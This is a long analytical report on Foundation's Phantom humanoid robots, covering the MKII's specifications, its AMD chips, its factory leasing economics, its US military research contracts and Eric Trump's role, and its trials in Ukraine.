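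More capable software would let the robot keep walking and searching without a link. The robot would still need the link for any step that a person has to approve, so if it needed permission to fire, it could not fire while the link was down.

### What changed in the MKII

According to InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026), field trials of the MK1 revealed three main faults: its battery ran out too soon, it had too little protection against damp and dust, and it could not carry heavy loads. The trials also showed that a robot in the field needs tougher joints and must be able to stand up after a fall. Robotic Gizmos had already listed the MK1 as able to do this, but perhaps it could only do so on a flat floor and not outdoors.

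| | Phantom MK1 | Phantom MKII |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 175 cm (180 cm on Foundation's page) | 183 cm |
| Weight | About 80 kg | About 88 kg |
| Stated payload | 20 kg (also given as 23–27 kg and 40 kg) | Up to 90 kg, held close to the body |
| Battery | No capacity on Foundation's page | 3 kWh |
| Running time | Too short in field trials | Four to six hours, less at full load |
| Weather protection | Too little against damp and dust | IP67 |
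| Joint modules | Cycloidal gears | About a quarter more compact; workers can replace them on site |
| Cost of parts | About $100,000 is the catalogue price of the whole robot | Half that of the MK1's parts |
| Software | Language model for planning | Cortex II, which learns from demonstrations |

The MKII's figures come from Antipov, who takes them from Foundation. Pathak said the new joint modules were about a quarter more compact and performed more than one and a half times as well. If "performed" refers to torque, the actuators now deliver about twice as much torque per litre as before. InternetUA attributes the lower cost of parts to a simpler design. Removing enough parts can make a robot both stronger and cheaper, but Foundation has not shown which parts it removed.

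The payload increase is much larger than the company once planned. Sacra described an MK2 with redesigned actuators and 30 percent more payload, which would have meant 26 kg if the MK1 could carry 20 kg. The stated figure is now 90 kg, more than three times that. Some of the difference may come from how Foundation measures payload, since the 90 kg applies only when the robot holds the load close to its body.

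### Carrying 90 kilograms

The farther a load is held in front of the shoulders, the more torque they need. Holding 90 kg with its centre 20 cm in front of the shoulders takes about 177 newton-metres, or 88 for each shoulder. At 60 cm it takes about 530, or 265 for each shoulder. Each of the MK1's shoulders peaked at 119. If the MKII's are one and a half times as strong, they reach about 180, which makes the claim plausible for a sack held against the chest but not for a crate on outstretched arms.

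A 90 kg load held 30 cm in front of the 88 kg robot also shifts their combined centre of mass forward by about 15 cm, roughly to the front of a human-sized foot. The robot has to lean back to avoid toppling. It has little room for error on stairs or loose ground, and a fall would bring down 178 kg of robot and cargo.

Carrying the load also shortens the running time. A 3 kWh battery that lasts four to six hours supplies an average of 500 to 750 watts. A full load doubles the total weight, so if power use rises in proportion, the robot needs 1,000 to 1,500 watts and runs for two to three hours.

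This is a rough estimate. The computers and cameras use the same power whatever the robot carries, so it may last somewhat longer. But a motor's heat loss grows with the square of its torque, so a joint pushing twice as hard wastes about four times as much energy. Even standing still with a heavy crate drains the robot's battery, much as a person's arms tire from holding a full suitcase.

In two hours at top speed, an MK1 would cover about 12 km, or 6 km out and 6 km back. A heavily loaded robot would probably walk more slowly, though it would be lighter on the return trip. Even the unloaded running time is shorter than an eight-hour factory shift, so workers would have to recharge the robot or change its battery at least once.

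Foundation can't easily solve this with a bigger battery. Lithium-ion cells typically store 200 to 250 watt-hours per kilogram, so 3 kWh of cells weigh 12 to 15 kg without a casing. Doubling the capacity would add at least that much again, and the robot would need more power to carry the extra weight.

### Weatherproofing and the evidence for it

IP67 is a rating from an international standard for how well a casing keeps out solids and water. The 6 means that no dust gets in, and the 7 means that the device survives half an hour under a metre of water. A robot with this rating should be able to work in rain and survive a fall into a puddle. The rating doesn't cover strong jets of water, which require a separate test, so cleaning the robot with a pressure washer may not be safe.

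Sealing the robot makes it harder to cool. Nearly all of the 500 to 750 watts eventually turns into heat, about as much as a small electric heater gives off, and no outside air can blow through the body to remove it. At full load on a hot day, the motors might have to slow down well before the battery is empty. The seals also complicate repairs, because whoever replaces a joint module on site, possibly in a muddy field, has to keep grit out of the new seal.

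Foundation also claims that the MKII can see in every direction and tolerates "100G" of vibration, or 100 times the acceleration due to gravity, according to The Next Web's *AMD teams up with Eric Trump-backed Foundation to build humanoid robots* (2026). A vibration figure means little without a frequency and duration, and 100G looks more like a limit for a single sharp knock.

So far, the only evidence of these abilities comes from Foundation, which released recordings of a load test on a special rig and of the robot working in water and dust. Antipov notes that no independent test has confirmed that the MKII can carry its maximum load in bad weather. A rig test can show that the joints are strong enough, but not that the robot can walk across wet rubble with 90 kg in its arms, which is much closer to the work Foundation has in mind.

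The evidence for the MK1 is better because several reporters saw it in person. They saw it walk, fall, copy gestures and handle light objects, but none of this tested whether it could carry a heavy load or work a long day.

### Cortex II and learning from demonstrations

Foundation presented a new AI system, Cortex II, with the MKII. A person shows the robot a task several times instead of programming each movement. Pathak says 60 demonstrations are enough for some tasks.

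Bild explains in *Teaching Robots Through VR* that teleoperation is one of the best ways to record such demonstrations. An operator steers the robot through the task while a computer saves the camera images and the robot's movements. Training then adjusts a neural network until it can predict the operator's next action from the images. When the robot works alone, the network repeatedly predicts what an operator would do next, and the robot does it.

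Antipov says Cortex II learns by observing a person's actions, which could also mean filming someone doing the task with their own hands. Filming would be faster and would not require a robot. But human and robot hands differ in shape and strength, so the software would have to translate every movement, and a film doesn't show how hard the person was gripping.

Sixty demonstrations of two minutes each would take only two hours to record. Sixty is a believable number for a narrow task, especially if Foundation has already trained the network on many other tasks and only needs to adapt it. A robot might learn to move one type of case from a certain shelf to a certain trolley, but that doesn't mean it could move a wet canvas bag from the back of a truck at night.

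The usual trouble with this method is that small errors build up. If the robot reaches a few centimetres too far and nudges the case, the pictures look slightly different from any in the demonstrations. The next prediction is therefore worse, and the case moves further out of place. Good training data includes mistakes and recoveries, which expert operators rarely demonstrate unless asked.

Long tasks are harder for the same reason. If the robot gets each step of a 20-step task right 99 percent of the time, it completes the whole task without a mistake about 82 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, that drops to 36 percent. The number of demonstrations is therefore much less informative than the success rate on cases the robot has never handled, and Pathak's claim includes no success rate.

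### The AMD processors

On 23 July 2026, Foundation announced that it would build the MKII with AMD's Ryzen AI Embedded X100 processors. Jain reported that the companies would develop robots together for industrial and military use, and that they did not disclose the deal's value.

Each X100 combines three kinds of processor on one chip (AMD, 2026). Up to 16 general-purpose cores can run the robot's control software, a graphics processor can process images and run large AI models, and a neural processor runs AI models using less power. All three share the same memory, so the robot doesn't lose time copying camera images from one to another. AMD designed the chip for temperatures from −40 to 105 degrees Celsius, which suits a sealed robot that works outdoors.

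Foundation also uses AMD's FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. These chips are good at repeating a fixed calculation at precise times. The Next Web reports that they coordinate 23 degrees of freedom and process rapid signals from touch sensors, mainly for the hands. Foundation's Andrea Esposito described this as "a single deterministic control loop", meaning every cycle takes a predictable time. If a wet bottle begins to slip, the fingers have to tighten within milliseconds, so a controller that is fast on average but sometimes late could drop it.

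The company's speed claims are harder to interpret. Pathak cited 2.5 times faster "CPU inference" and three times faster training than with Nvidia's products, at equal model quality, according to Fierce Sensors' *AMD goes big on robots, physical AI with X100 SoC*. CPU inference means running a finished AI model on a chip's general-purpose cores. Robots usually run large AI models on a graphics or neural processor instead, so the comparison may not cover the processor that matters most. Companies normally train models in data centres, and faster training would not make a finished robot react faster. The Next Web notes that Foundation published neither the benchmarks nor the names of the Nvidia parts.

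AMD gives more detail about its comparisons, though it commissioned some of them and ran many on a similar chip configured to imitate the X100. It reports that the X100 has up to three times the peak speed of Nvidia's Jetson T5000 in 32-bit arithmetic. That speed is useful for processing signals, but AI models on robots often use less precise numbers to save time and power.

AMD ran its stand-in chip at 45 watts in some tests and allowed up to 120 watts in others. That would be 6 to 24 percent of the power used by a robot that averages 500 to 750 watts. Running large AI models for much of the day could therefore noticeably reduce the robot's working time.

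AMD began sending samples of the X100 to customers in June 2026 and expected production chips in the last quarter of the year. Foundation planned to start making the MKII in early 2027, so a delay of only a few months at AMD could also delay the robot.

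## Factory work and the price of a robot

Foundation leases Phantoms to factories for about $100,000 a year each. It also sells a defence version, equipped for reconnaissance and moving materials, for $300,000. The Next Web reported both prices in July 2026. Selling robots outright was a change of plan. In November 2025 Pathak told Koetsier that Foundation leased its robots and would probably continue to, and a month later Alleyne wrote that it intended to lease them to government customers too.

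A factory that leases a Phantom for three years pays as much as a military customer pays to buy one. If the robot lasted the six to eight years Pathak hopes for, the lease would bring in $600,000 to $800,000. But Sacra lists the cost of maintaining, upgrading and replacing leased robots among Foundation's main risks. When Foundation sells a robot, it gets about twice what an MK1 costs to build and leaves much of that risk to the buyer.

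In an early 2025 interview with Asplund, *Sankaet Pathak, CEO of Foundation, on why humanoids win in robotics*, Pathak explained why a factory might want a humanoid. Conventional automation can take 12 to 18 months to install, but a humanoid could take a worker's place whenever one quits. Foundation therefore looks for high-turnover jobs, where a factory may have to replace its whole workforce within one or two years. Before starting the company, Pathak and a co-founder toured factories and concluded that most such jobs need two hands, for instance to carry a car bumper.

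### Two robots at a car plant

Pathak described the robots' first job, at a car plant, in theCUBE's video interview *Sankaet Pathak, Foundation Future Industries*, published on 20 June 2025. The robot picks up a part from a conveyor belt, sticks a label on it, checks it for faults and puts it in a rack. When the rack is full, somebody takes it to final assembly. Pathak called the task "cladding", a word carmakers use for the plastic trim on the outside of a car.

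The robot doing this work in June was a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base. Pathak told theCUBE that Foundation would retire nearly all its wheeled robots by the end of the year. Wheeled robots are slower in tight spaces because they have to drive back and forth to turn around, while robots with legs can turn on the spot. Foundation's website uses the name MK1 for the wheeled robot of December 2024 and Mk1.1 for the version with legs, so some of the factory work the company credits to the MK1 was done by the wheeled robot.

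By late November 2025, Foundation had two robots at the plant, sharing a production cell, a small work area for one set of tasks. According to the company's timeline, Phantom took over the cell in September and by December was working 24 hours a day, five days a week. Pathak told Koetsier that Foundation was the only American humanoid company he knew of whose robot worked three full shifts a day. He said this was possible because the robot stays plugged into the mains and its low-friction gears keep the motors from overheating.

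It's less clear how much help the robots needed. In June they had managed about two hours without a person stepping in, and Pathak was aiming for six, the actual working time in a shift. At one intervention every two hours, a robot would need help eight or nine times over three shifts. Foundation's later figure of 24 hours a day is the robots' schedule and doesn't show how often people intervened.

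Pathak also told theCUBE that Foundation didn't put a teleoperator behind its robots. Yet he had told Asplund that a person must be ready to take over when the software makes a mistake, or the whole production line could stop. Both statements can be true if the operator is on call and steers the robot only when the software fails.

Pathak did not name the plant to Koetsier, and The Next Web named no customer eight months later. This account of the work therefore rests on Foundation's word. That matters more than usual because General Motors had denied a deal that Foundation claimed to have with it.

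### The claim of 24,000 vehicles

Foundation says its MK1 robots helped build more than 24,000 cars in 2025, The Next Web reported. As few as two robots could have reached that total, because handling one piece of trim on a car counts as helping to build it.

If the two robots worked 18 hours a day, five days a week, from the start of September to the end of December, and handled one part per car, they would have had to handle about 280 parts a day between them to reach 24,000 cars. That is one part every eight minutes per robot, or one every two minutes if each car needed four parts. Both paces are plausible for picking up a part, labelling it and putting it in a rack.

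The number of cars also depends mostly on how busy the plant was. A fast assembly line turns out about one car a minute, so 24,000 cars could pass one work station in 400 hours, or 22 days of three six-hour shifts. Parts handled per hour, the share the robot dropped or mislabelled, and how often a person had to help would measure the robot's work much better.

### Other customers and contracted revenue

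Phantom was "being tested in factories and dockyards from Atlanta to Singapore" in early 2026, according to Campbell. A test is a much smaller commitment than a lease, and dockyards are difficult for the MK1 because it works poorly in damp and dusty conditions. Simplify's *Chief Designer*, a job listing that also reprints news reports about Foundation, includes a company description that mentions pilots in consumer goods, beverages and glass production.

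In July 2026 Foundation put its contracted annual recurring revenue at $100 million. Customers would pay this amount each year if every signed contract were in force, but The Next Web pointed out that Foundation had not yet received the money. At $100,000 per robot per year, $100 million would require 1,000 leased robots. Foundation had built at most about 240 by December. Leasing all of them would have brought in $24 million a year, so about three quarters of the contracted revenue depended on robots that did not exist yet. Wilkins reported that on 30 October the company could not pay its staff on time.

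Foundation may also have put less effort into factory work over time. A former employee said in Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) that the company turned from factories to defence during 2025 and that at least two people quit over it. Pathak had already listed defence among Foundation's markets in the interview with Asplund early that year, but the employee's account suggests that some staff had joined to build factory robots and saw the company's priorities change.

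### What an hour of robot work costs

The lease costs the same however much the robot works, so the more hours the factory can use it, the less each hour costs. If the robot needs two hours for a job that takes a person one, the factory pays for two robot hours to get one hour's worth of human work.

| Robot's schedule | Hours a year | Cost per hour at human speed | Cost of the same work at half speed |
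|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary shift | 2,000 | $50 | $100 |
| Three six-hour shifts, five days a week | 4,680 | $21 | $43 |
| 24 hours a day, five days a week | 6,240 | $16 | $32 |
| 20 hours a day, every day of the year | 7,300 | $14 | $27 |

The cheapest schedule, at $14 an hour, requires the robot to work weekends and holidays, which is more than Foundation says its robots do. On the three six-hour shifts Pathak described to theCUBE, the cost is about $21 at human speed. Pathak told Koetsier how long the robots worked but not how quickly, so it's unclear which of the last two columns is more accurate.

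A factory that runs only one shift has little reason to lease a Phantom. At $50 an hour, the robot would have to replace an expensive worker or do a job that nobody will take.

### Can one robot replace several workers?

Pathak says a Phantom could work nearly nonstop and replace multiple workers, according to Koetsier. The argument is that one robot could cover all three shifts of a job that otherwise needs three people.

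Suppose each worker costs the factory $30 an hour in wages and benefits. Keeping one worker on each of three eight-hour shifts, five days a week, then costs about $187,000 a year. One robot that keeps up with the workers would save the factory about $87,000 a year, after its $100,000 lease. But if the factory needs two robots to do the same work, the leases cost $200,000, about $13,000 more than the workers. Foundation had two robots on its one production cell. If two people used to work there on each shift, each robot replaced three workers. If only one did, each robot replaced one and a half, and keeping the people would have cost the factory less.

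Somebody also has to watch the robots, and at the same wage, keeping one person on every shift costs another $187,000 a year. If that person looks after only two robots, the cost is about $94,000 per robot, which is more than the robot saves. With three robots there is a small saving, and with ten the cost is about $19,000 each. So a factory with one or two Phantoms gains little unless its existing staff can help them between other tasks. If Foundation provides the operators, it has to pay them out of the $100,000. Pathak made a similar point to Asplund about robots that people steer all the time. Each would need three operators a day, so a fleet of 10,000 would need 30,000.

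The robots at the car plant ran on mains power, so battery life did not limit them. A BBC correspondent who saw the MK1 in June 2026 reported that it had no battery, in an article that Simplify reprints. Mains power works for a robot that moves a few steps between a conveyor and a rack, but not for one that carries boxes across a warehouse. The MKII's battery would need at least three charges for 18 hours of work, and unless workers swap batteries, the robot would replace fewer people because it would have to stop to charge.

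Repairs are harder to estimate. Pathak hopes the robots will "pretty much not break" during their working lives, but even six years of three six-hour shifts is about 28,000 hours. Foundation was only 18 months old when Pathak said this, so it could not have run any robot for nearly that long. The BBC reported that the MK1 could not get up after a fall. A fall in a factory would therefore stop the work until people had lifted the 80 kg machine back onto its feet.

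The robot's hands also limit which workers it could replace. Pathak told Koetsier that the hands have about 12 degrees of freedom and can open and close, but cannot spread their fingers or move each finger separately. He was happy with them for picking up large parts, but the BBC described them as lacking strength and dexterity, with no proper wrists. A worker in the same cell could probably also free a jammed conveyor, peel off a crooked label or help at the next station, and a factory that replaced that worker would need someone else to do these things.

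Foundation was developing a second design for Phantom's hand, with most of the motors in the forearm and tendons running to the fingers. Pathak called it the last piece of hardware the company had to perfect. Until the hand is perfected, Phantom can replace several workers only in a factory that runs day and night, and only if their whole job is moving large parts around a small space.

### Humanoids at other carmakers

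BMW's experience with the robot maker Figure shows why a customer's account matters. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said a "fleet" of its humanoids was already at work for BMW. But a BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until some time in March, a single Figure robot had operated at the plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and only outside production hours. It was practising picking up and placing parts.

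BMW had successfully completed its first humanoid pilot at Spartanburg by February 2026 and chose its Leipzig plant for another, according to Torka in *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany*, a company press release. BMW has also described a new humanoid project at Spartanburg, in which automated vehicles take parts to assembly workers in the order they need them. It sees humanoids as an addition to its existing automation, mainly for work that is monotonous, physically awkward or dangerous. Foundation wants Phantom to do similar work, but unlike BMW, Foundation's carmaker has not publicly confirmed its involvement in trials.

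Unlike BMW, Mercedes-Benz has bought a stake in its humanoid supplier, Apptronik, whose robots it is testing in a couple of its German factories, according to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026). But Dean Fankhauser of the humanoid marketplace Robozaps told the BBC that today's commercial models can barely handle packing in a warehouse.

Hyundai's plan is the closest to Foundation's in size. The carmaker owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the Atlas humanoid, and can put the robots to work in its own factories. It is also investing up to $26 billion in the United States, though much of that is for steel and cars. Even with these advantages, Hyundai plans to reach 30,000 robots a year by 2028, Axios reports, whereas Foundation had planned to build 40,000 in 2027.

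## The US military research contracts and Eric Trump's role

Reporters can check at least part of Foundation's military business because US agencies publish their contracts, whereas nobody outside the company has confirmed its work at the car plant. In February 2026, NBC Bay Area found in federal contracting data that Foundation had at least $18 million in contracts with the Army, Air Force and Navy, Abdullahi reported. By March the company's total was $24 million. This is the combined value of several research contracts, though many headlines have since described it as a single "$24 million Pentagon contract".

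### The three phases of SBIR

At least one of the contracts came through Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a programme in which federal agencies pay small companies for research the agencies need. A project normally goes through three phases.

In Phase I, a company studies whether its idea is feasible, and in Phase II it builds a prototype. Usually, only companies that have completed Phase I can apply for Phase II, according to HigherGov's federal contract database entry *Safe Falling and Failing For Humanoid Robots* (2026). The Army pays up to $250,000 for Phase I, and up to $1.7 million to companies that are ready to go straight to Phase II, according to the U.S. Army's *Army awards nearly $9M to small businesses*.

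Phase III covers any later work, from more research to full production. The agency has to pay for it from its ordinary budget, but the law doesn't cap the amount. The agency can also give the company the contract without inviting other bids, because the company already competed for the earlier phases.

Phase III contracts vary a great deal. In 2025 the signal-processing company Pareto Frontier won one to continue work it began in 2020 under two Navy research topics. Its system removes radio interference, and the Navy will build it into its communication terminals, according to Navy STP's *Spring 2026 Transitions Newsletter* (2026). The drone company Firestorm Labs has an Air Force Phase III contract worth up to $100 million through December 2031, but the Air Force committed only $5,000 at the start, according to Defense Daily's *Contract award Firestorm Labs*.

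Foundation also has a Phase III award. Campbell's TIME feature, which appears in full in The Independent (Uganda)'s *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), describes the award as "effectively making it an approved military vendor". That description is generous, because the award makes it easier for agencies to buy from Foundation but doesn't require them to, and a company can get one before its robot has passed any military test.

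### Boardwalk Robotics

Getting from Phase I to Phase III normally takes several years, and Foundation was less than two years old when Campbell reported its award. It probably got there faster by buying Boardwalk Robotics, a small company in Pensacola, Florida. Wilkins dates the purchase to 2024 and writes that the $24 million reportedly resulted from the purchase. Under SBIR rules, a company that takes over another's SBIR work can receive Phase III contracts that build on that work.

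Boardwalk worked closely with the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), a non-profit that has built humanoids with military funding for years. According to the BBC report in Hiru News, Foundation bought an IHMC spin-out for part of its core technology. The report doesn't name the company, but Boardwalk fits the description. Boardwalk may also be the actuator company that Pathak told Koetsier about.

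IHMC and Boardwalk developed a humanoid called Nadia. IHMC's *Nadia Humanoid Project* lists the Office of Naval Research, the Army Research Laboratory and NASA among their funders. The Navy's SquadBot programme led to both Nadia and a later robot, Alex, according to a speaker's biography in Georgia Tech's *Upcoming Events* (2026). Boardwalk seems to have kept its name and its ties to IHMC after the sale, since Curry (2026), in *Meet ‘Alex’*, still described it as the institute's commercial partner in April 2026.

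Boardwalk also had its own SBIR awards. In October 2020 it began a year-long Phase I project for the Army on SupplyBot, a humanoid that would bring supplies to soldiers in places ordinary ground vehicles can't reach, according to inknowvation's *SupplyBot*. In 2023 it won a Phase I award from NASA for software that recognizes objects and plans how to grasp them, which the government's SBIR website lists as *Handler*.

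These two awards total $267,858, about 1% of $24 million. They would have been worth much more to Foundation as a way into Phase III. Any federal agency can build on another agency's SBIR work, so even the NASA award could have led to a military contract. SupplyBot seems the more likely starting point, since Foundation also wants Phantom to carry supplies where wheeled and tracked vehicles cannot go.

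### What the $24 million consists of

Sources differ on whether the $24 million comes from one contract or several. Campbell describes it as the combined value of research contracts with the Army, Navy and Air Force, and the BBC also refers to contracts in the plural. The Deep Dive's *Corruption In Plain Sight* gives the same account. Semafor, however, reported on 3 April 2026 that Foundation "recently inked a $24 million deal". Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* then called it a contract that Foundation had recently secured. In November, IBTimes UK's *Eric Trump-Backed Military Robot Startup Touted $24M Pentagon Deal* (2026) still called it a single deal.

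The Navy has a single contract of about this size, but it is with IHMC. In August 2025 the Office of Naval Research agreed to pay the institute up to $24.8 million for SquadBot V3, a humanoid for outdoor work in cities, according to HigherGov's *N0001425C2410* (2025). The similarity to Foundation's $24 million is probably a coincidence, despite Boardwalk's partnership with IHMC, because HigherGov lists no subcontractors and Foundation's total covers three services.

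| Award | Recipient | Agency and date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupplyBot, SBIR Phase I | Boardwalk | Army, October 2020 to October 2021 | Humanoid to resupply soldiers | $111,359 |
| Handler, SBIR Phase I | Boardwalk | NASA, 2023 | Software for recognizing and grasping objects | $156,499 |
| SquadBot V3 | IHMC | Navy, August 2025 | Humanoid for outdoor work in cities | Up to $24.8 million, with $1.3 million committed at the start |
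| Several contracts, counted by NBC Bay Area | Foundation | Army, Navy and Air Force, by February 2026 | Mainly research and logistics | At least $18 million |

The Navy committed only about 5% of the SquadBot contract's maximum value when work began. That maximum, or ceiling, is the most the agency might spend. Its obligations are the amounts it has legally committed so far, and it usually pays later, as the company does the work. Neither Campbell nor the BBC specifies whether the $24 million is a ceiling, the amount obligated or the amount paid. If it is a ceiling and the three services had also committed 5%, Foundation could count on only $1.2 million.

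This might also explain why NBC Bay Area found $18 million only weeks before Campbell reported $24 million. The station may have added up obligations, while Foundation added up ceilings. Or the station may have missed the newest contracts, because the Defense Department generally waits 90 days before releasing contract data.

### What the military is paying for

The contracts pay for feasibility tests in inspection, logistics and weapons handling, according to The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots*. Pathak told the BBC that the US pilot covers handling weapons but not firing them. Foundation's talks with the administration about arming the robot were separate.

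The most dangerous task is helping soldiers enter a defended building. Campbell reported in March that Foundation was about to begin tests with the Marine Corps' "methods of entry" course, in which Phantoms would learn to put explosives on doors. The soldier who normally does this must stand in front of a door that someone may be about to shoot through. A robot could do this instead without firing a gun.

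This is still a demanding job for Phantom, which has to carry the charge to the door, press it on firmly enough to stay there and get out of the way, all with hands that cannot move each finger separately. During Campbell's visit to Foundation, a Phantom fell over more than once. A fall would be far more serious if the robot were holding explosives with soldiers waiting behind it. Other humanoids have this problem too, and in June 2026 the Air Force invited small companies to research how humanoids can fall and fail safely, according to HigherGov. The projects are due to last two years, so they will not produce final results before the second half of 2028.

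Foundation's timetable is less clear. In June the company hoped the US military would test its robots within 12 to 18 months, or between June and December 2027, according to eWeek's *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military Missions* (2026). A few weeks earlier, The Next Web had reported that Foundation wanted its robots on US front lines within 18 months. These are very different goals, since the military would normally test a robot for some time before sending it to the front. A Pentagon spokesman told Campbell only that the Pentagon "continues to explore the development of militarized humanoid prototypes".

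### Why a research contract is not an order

If the Army ordered robots, it would agree on a number, a price and a delivery date, and it could reject robots that did not meet its requirements. Under a research contract, the company mainly has to provide research work, such as tests, data, reports and perhaps a prototype. It can fulfil the contract even if the tests show that the robot is not good enough.

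The amounts are also small compared with the production plan. At $300,000 for each defence robot, $24 million would buy only 80 Phantoms, even if Foundation spent none of it on research. Selling the military all 50,000 at that price would bring in $15 billion.

Research can lead to an order, and Phase III makes that easier because the agency doesn't have to hold another competition. But the Army, Navy or Air Force would still have to choose the robot over other things it could buy with the same money. The trials could help Foundation make that case, or they could show that a tracked robot does the job better.

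### The Army's humanoid contest

The Army has also been looking at other companies' humanoids. Dean Fankhauser of Robozaps pointed the BBC to an Army contest as a sign of military interest. The contest, xTechHumanoid, offers up to $490,000 in prizes and is open to US and foreign companies and non-profits, according to Hepburn (2025) in *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*.

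Entrants had until 1 October 2025 to submit a five-page paper. The Army planned to choose up to six complete humanoids and four subsystems, such as sensors or power systems, and to pay each finalist $25,000. The finalists would demonstrate their technology to military experts in August or September 2026. The Army would then award up to two prizes of $75,000 for complete humanoids and up to three prizes of $30,000 for subsystems.

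The Army set aside up to $1.25 million more for follow-on contracts. With the prizes, the total is up to $1.74 million, less than the price of six defence Phantoms. Hepburn writes that the Army wants to find out how good humanoids are now and which technology could be useful in the near, medium and long term. The Army is therefore presumably not about to order thousands of them.

Foundation may not have been allowed to enter. The rules exclude companies that already have a government contract for related work, and research on a military humanoid seems to qualify.

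### Eric Trump and the charge of corruption

Campbell revealed in March 2026 that Eric Trump had invested in Foundation and was its "newly appointed chief strategic adviser". On 23 April, Trump appeared with Pathak on the Fox Business programme *Mornings with Maria* and said, "We are America First. We have to win this race," according to The Deep Dive. He called the technology's uses "unlimited" and mentioned industry, the military and hospitality.

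Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called the contracts "corruption in plain sight", The Next Web reported. House Democrats also took the matter to inspectors general, according to Hoodline's *Eric Trump’s Robot Army* (2026). These watchdogs inside federal departments can obtain documents that reporters cannot, including records of why an official chose a company, but they cannot cancel a contract.

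Critics are concerned because Eric Trump's father commands the armed forces and appoints the people who run the Pentagon. If the Pentagon gives Foundation more work, Eric Trump's shares may become more valuable. An official deciding on the next contract will know this, even if nobody in the Trump family contacts the Pentagon about it.

The arrangement is not necessarily illegal. The main federal conflict-of-interest law covers officials' own finances and those of their spouses and minor children, and it exempts the president. Eric Trump is an adult and runs a private business. Warren's charge is therefore better read as political, and proving that somebody broke procurement rules would require much more evidence than his investment.

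Foundation replied that Eric Trump had invested before he became an adviser, according to The Next Web and eWeek. This addresses the suspicion that the company gave him shares in return for his help. It does little to resolve the conflict of interest, because the earlier he invested, the more of the contracts the military services may have signed while he stood to gain from them.

The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, had previously said that neither the president nor his family engages in conflicts of interest, according to Ground News' *Elizabeth Warren Sounds Alarm On Eric Trump-Linked Company Getting Pentagon Deal*. Her general denial did not explain how Foundation won its contracts. The Pentagon spokesman's statement to Campbell was about research on humanoids and did not address Eric Trump's role either. Eric Trump made the case for the company on Fox Business by talking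 about the race with China.

The dispute goes well beyond Foundation. ABC News' *Trump sons' investments have won billions in Pentagon contracts since his election* (2026) linked the president's sons to far larger contracts than Foundation's $24 million, though that sum matters a lot to a startup with about 80 employees.

### Did the contracts come before Eric Trump?

- **October 2020 and 2023:** Boardwalk wins its two Phase I awards.
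- **2024:** Foundation buys Boardwalk.
- **October 2025:** Foundation is "actively seeking contracts" with the Defense Department, NewsNation reports.
- **28 November 2025:** Miller reports "ongoing discussions" with the department.
- **26 February 2026:** Abdullahi reports at least $18 million in contracts.
- **March 2026:** Campbell reports $24 million and Eric Trump's new post.
- **23 April 2026:** Eric Trump appears on Fox Business.

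At least $18 million of Foundation's $24 million in military research contracts was in federal data before Campbell revealed the role of Eric Trump, the president's son. Given the usual 90-day delay before contracts appear there, the services had probably signed most of them by late November 2025. Boardwalk's awards are older still, and the Army made the first of them more than three years before Foundation existed. These dates don't support the impression that Fox Business viewers could easily have formed, that Foundation won the $24 million after hiring Eric Trump.

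Foundation was still seeking contracts in October 2025. If it already had several by then, it could have inherited some through Boardwalk and been looking for new ones under its own name.

The order of events makes it unlikely that Eric Trump's work as an adviser won Foundation most of the $24 million, but his investment could have helped. Foundation has confirmed that the investment came first, but not when he made it. If he bought his shares in early 2025, the services could have signed most of the contracts afterwards. People can also give advice or make introductions long before they have a title. To settle the question, the inspectors general would need the dates of the investment and each contract, and the reasons officials gave for choosing the company.

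The dates also don't show whether future awards will be fair. Any new contract would come while Eric Trump is both an investor and an adviser. If it were a Phase III contract, the agency could sign it without considering any other company. This is normal in SBIR, and Firestorm Labs got its contract the same way. But without rival bids, the Pentagon would find it harder to show that it chose Phantom on merit.

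## Trials and sales talks: Ukraine, Gaza and the US border

In 2026, Foundation looked for customers by sending two Phantom robots to Ukraine for trials and taking one into tunnels in Gaza. Pathak said the company had also demonstrated the robot to officials from the US Department of Homeland Security. None of the three governments has announced a purchase.

### Two robots in Ukraine

Foundation delivered two MK1s to Ukraine in February 2026, at first to support reconnaissance near the front, according to *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company* (Levytska, 2026). Levytska writes for Ukrainska Pravda, one of Ukraine's main news sites, but her source was the American magazine TIME.

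*This startup wants to build an army of humanoid robot soldiers* reports that the robots went to "an undisclosed location" for "a closed pilot demonstration", and quotes a description of the place: "You can hear bombs go off." The robots may still have been far from the front, because Russia regularly attacks cities well behind it. Foundation calls the trial the first known deployment of humanoids in a combat theatre, The Next Web reported. A combat theatre is the whole region in which a war takes place, so the term would also cover a robot in a warehouse far from the front.

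It's also unclear how long the trial lasted. On 3 April Semafor reported that tests had begun. Ukrinform's later article, *US start-up plans to send new humanoid military robots to Ukraine*, cites CNBC and describes the tests as ongoing. The February demonstration may have been the start of a longer programme, or reporters may have described the same few visits differently.

Pathak said that the US government supported the tests and that Foundation carried them out with Ukrainian officials, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots*. He didn't specify who controlled the robots. If Foundation's engineers did, the trial mostly tested the machine, because an engineer who has worked with a robot for a year knows which movements to avoid. A soldier with a few days of training doesn't, so if Ukrainian soldiers controlled the robots, the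 trial also tested whether an army could use them.

Almost everything publicly known about the trial comes from Foundation. Militarnyi, a Ukrainian military news site, quotes no Ukrainian official or soldier in its article. Ukrinform, the state news agency, relied on CNBC, although it could easily have asked the government. United24 Media, which the government runs, repeated what LeBlanc had told TIME.

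### What the robots did

The two robots mainly worked on logistics in dangerous areas, Militarnyi reports. Politis reports that Pathak told Euronews their tasks included moving supplies between indoor and outdoor areas and mapping the insides of buildings. The company also tried out weapons in Ukraine, according to the BBC.

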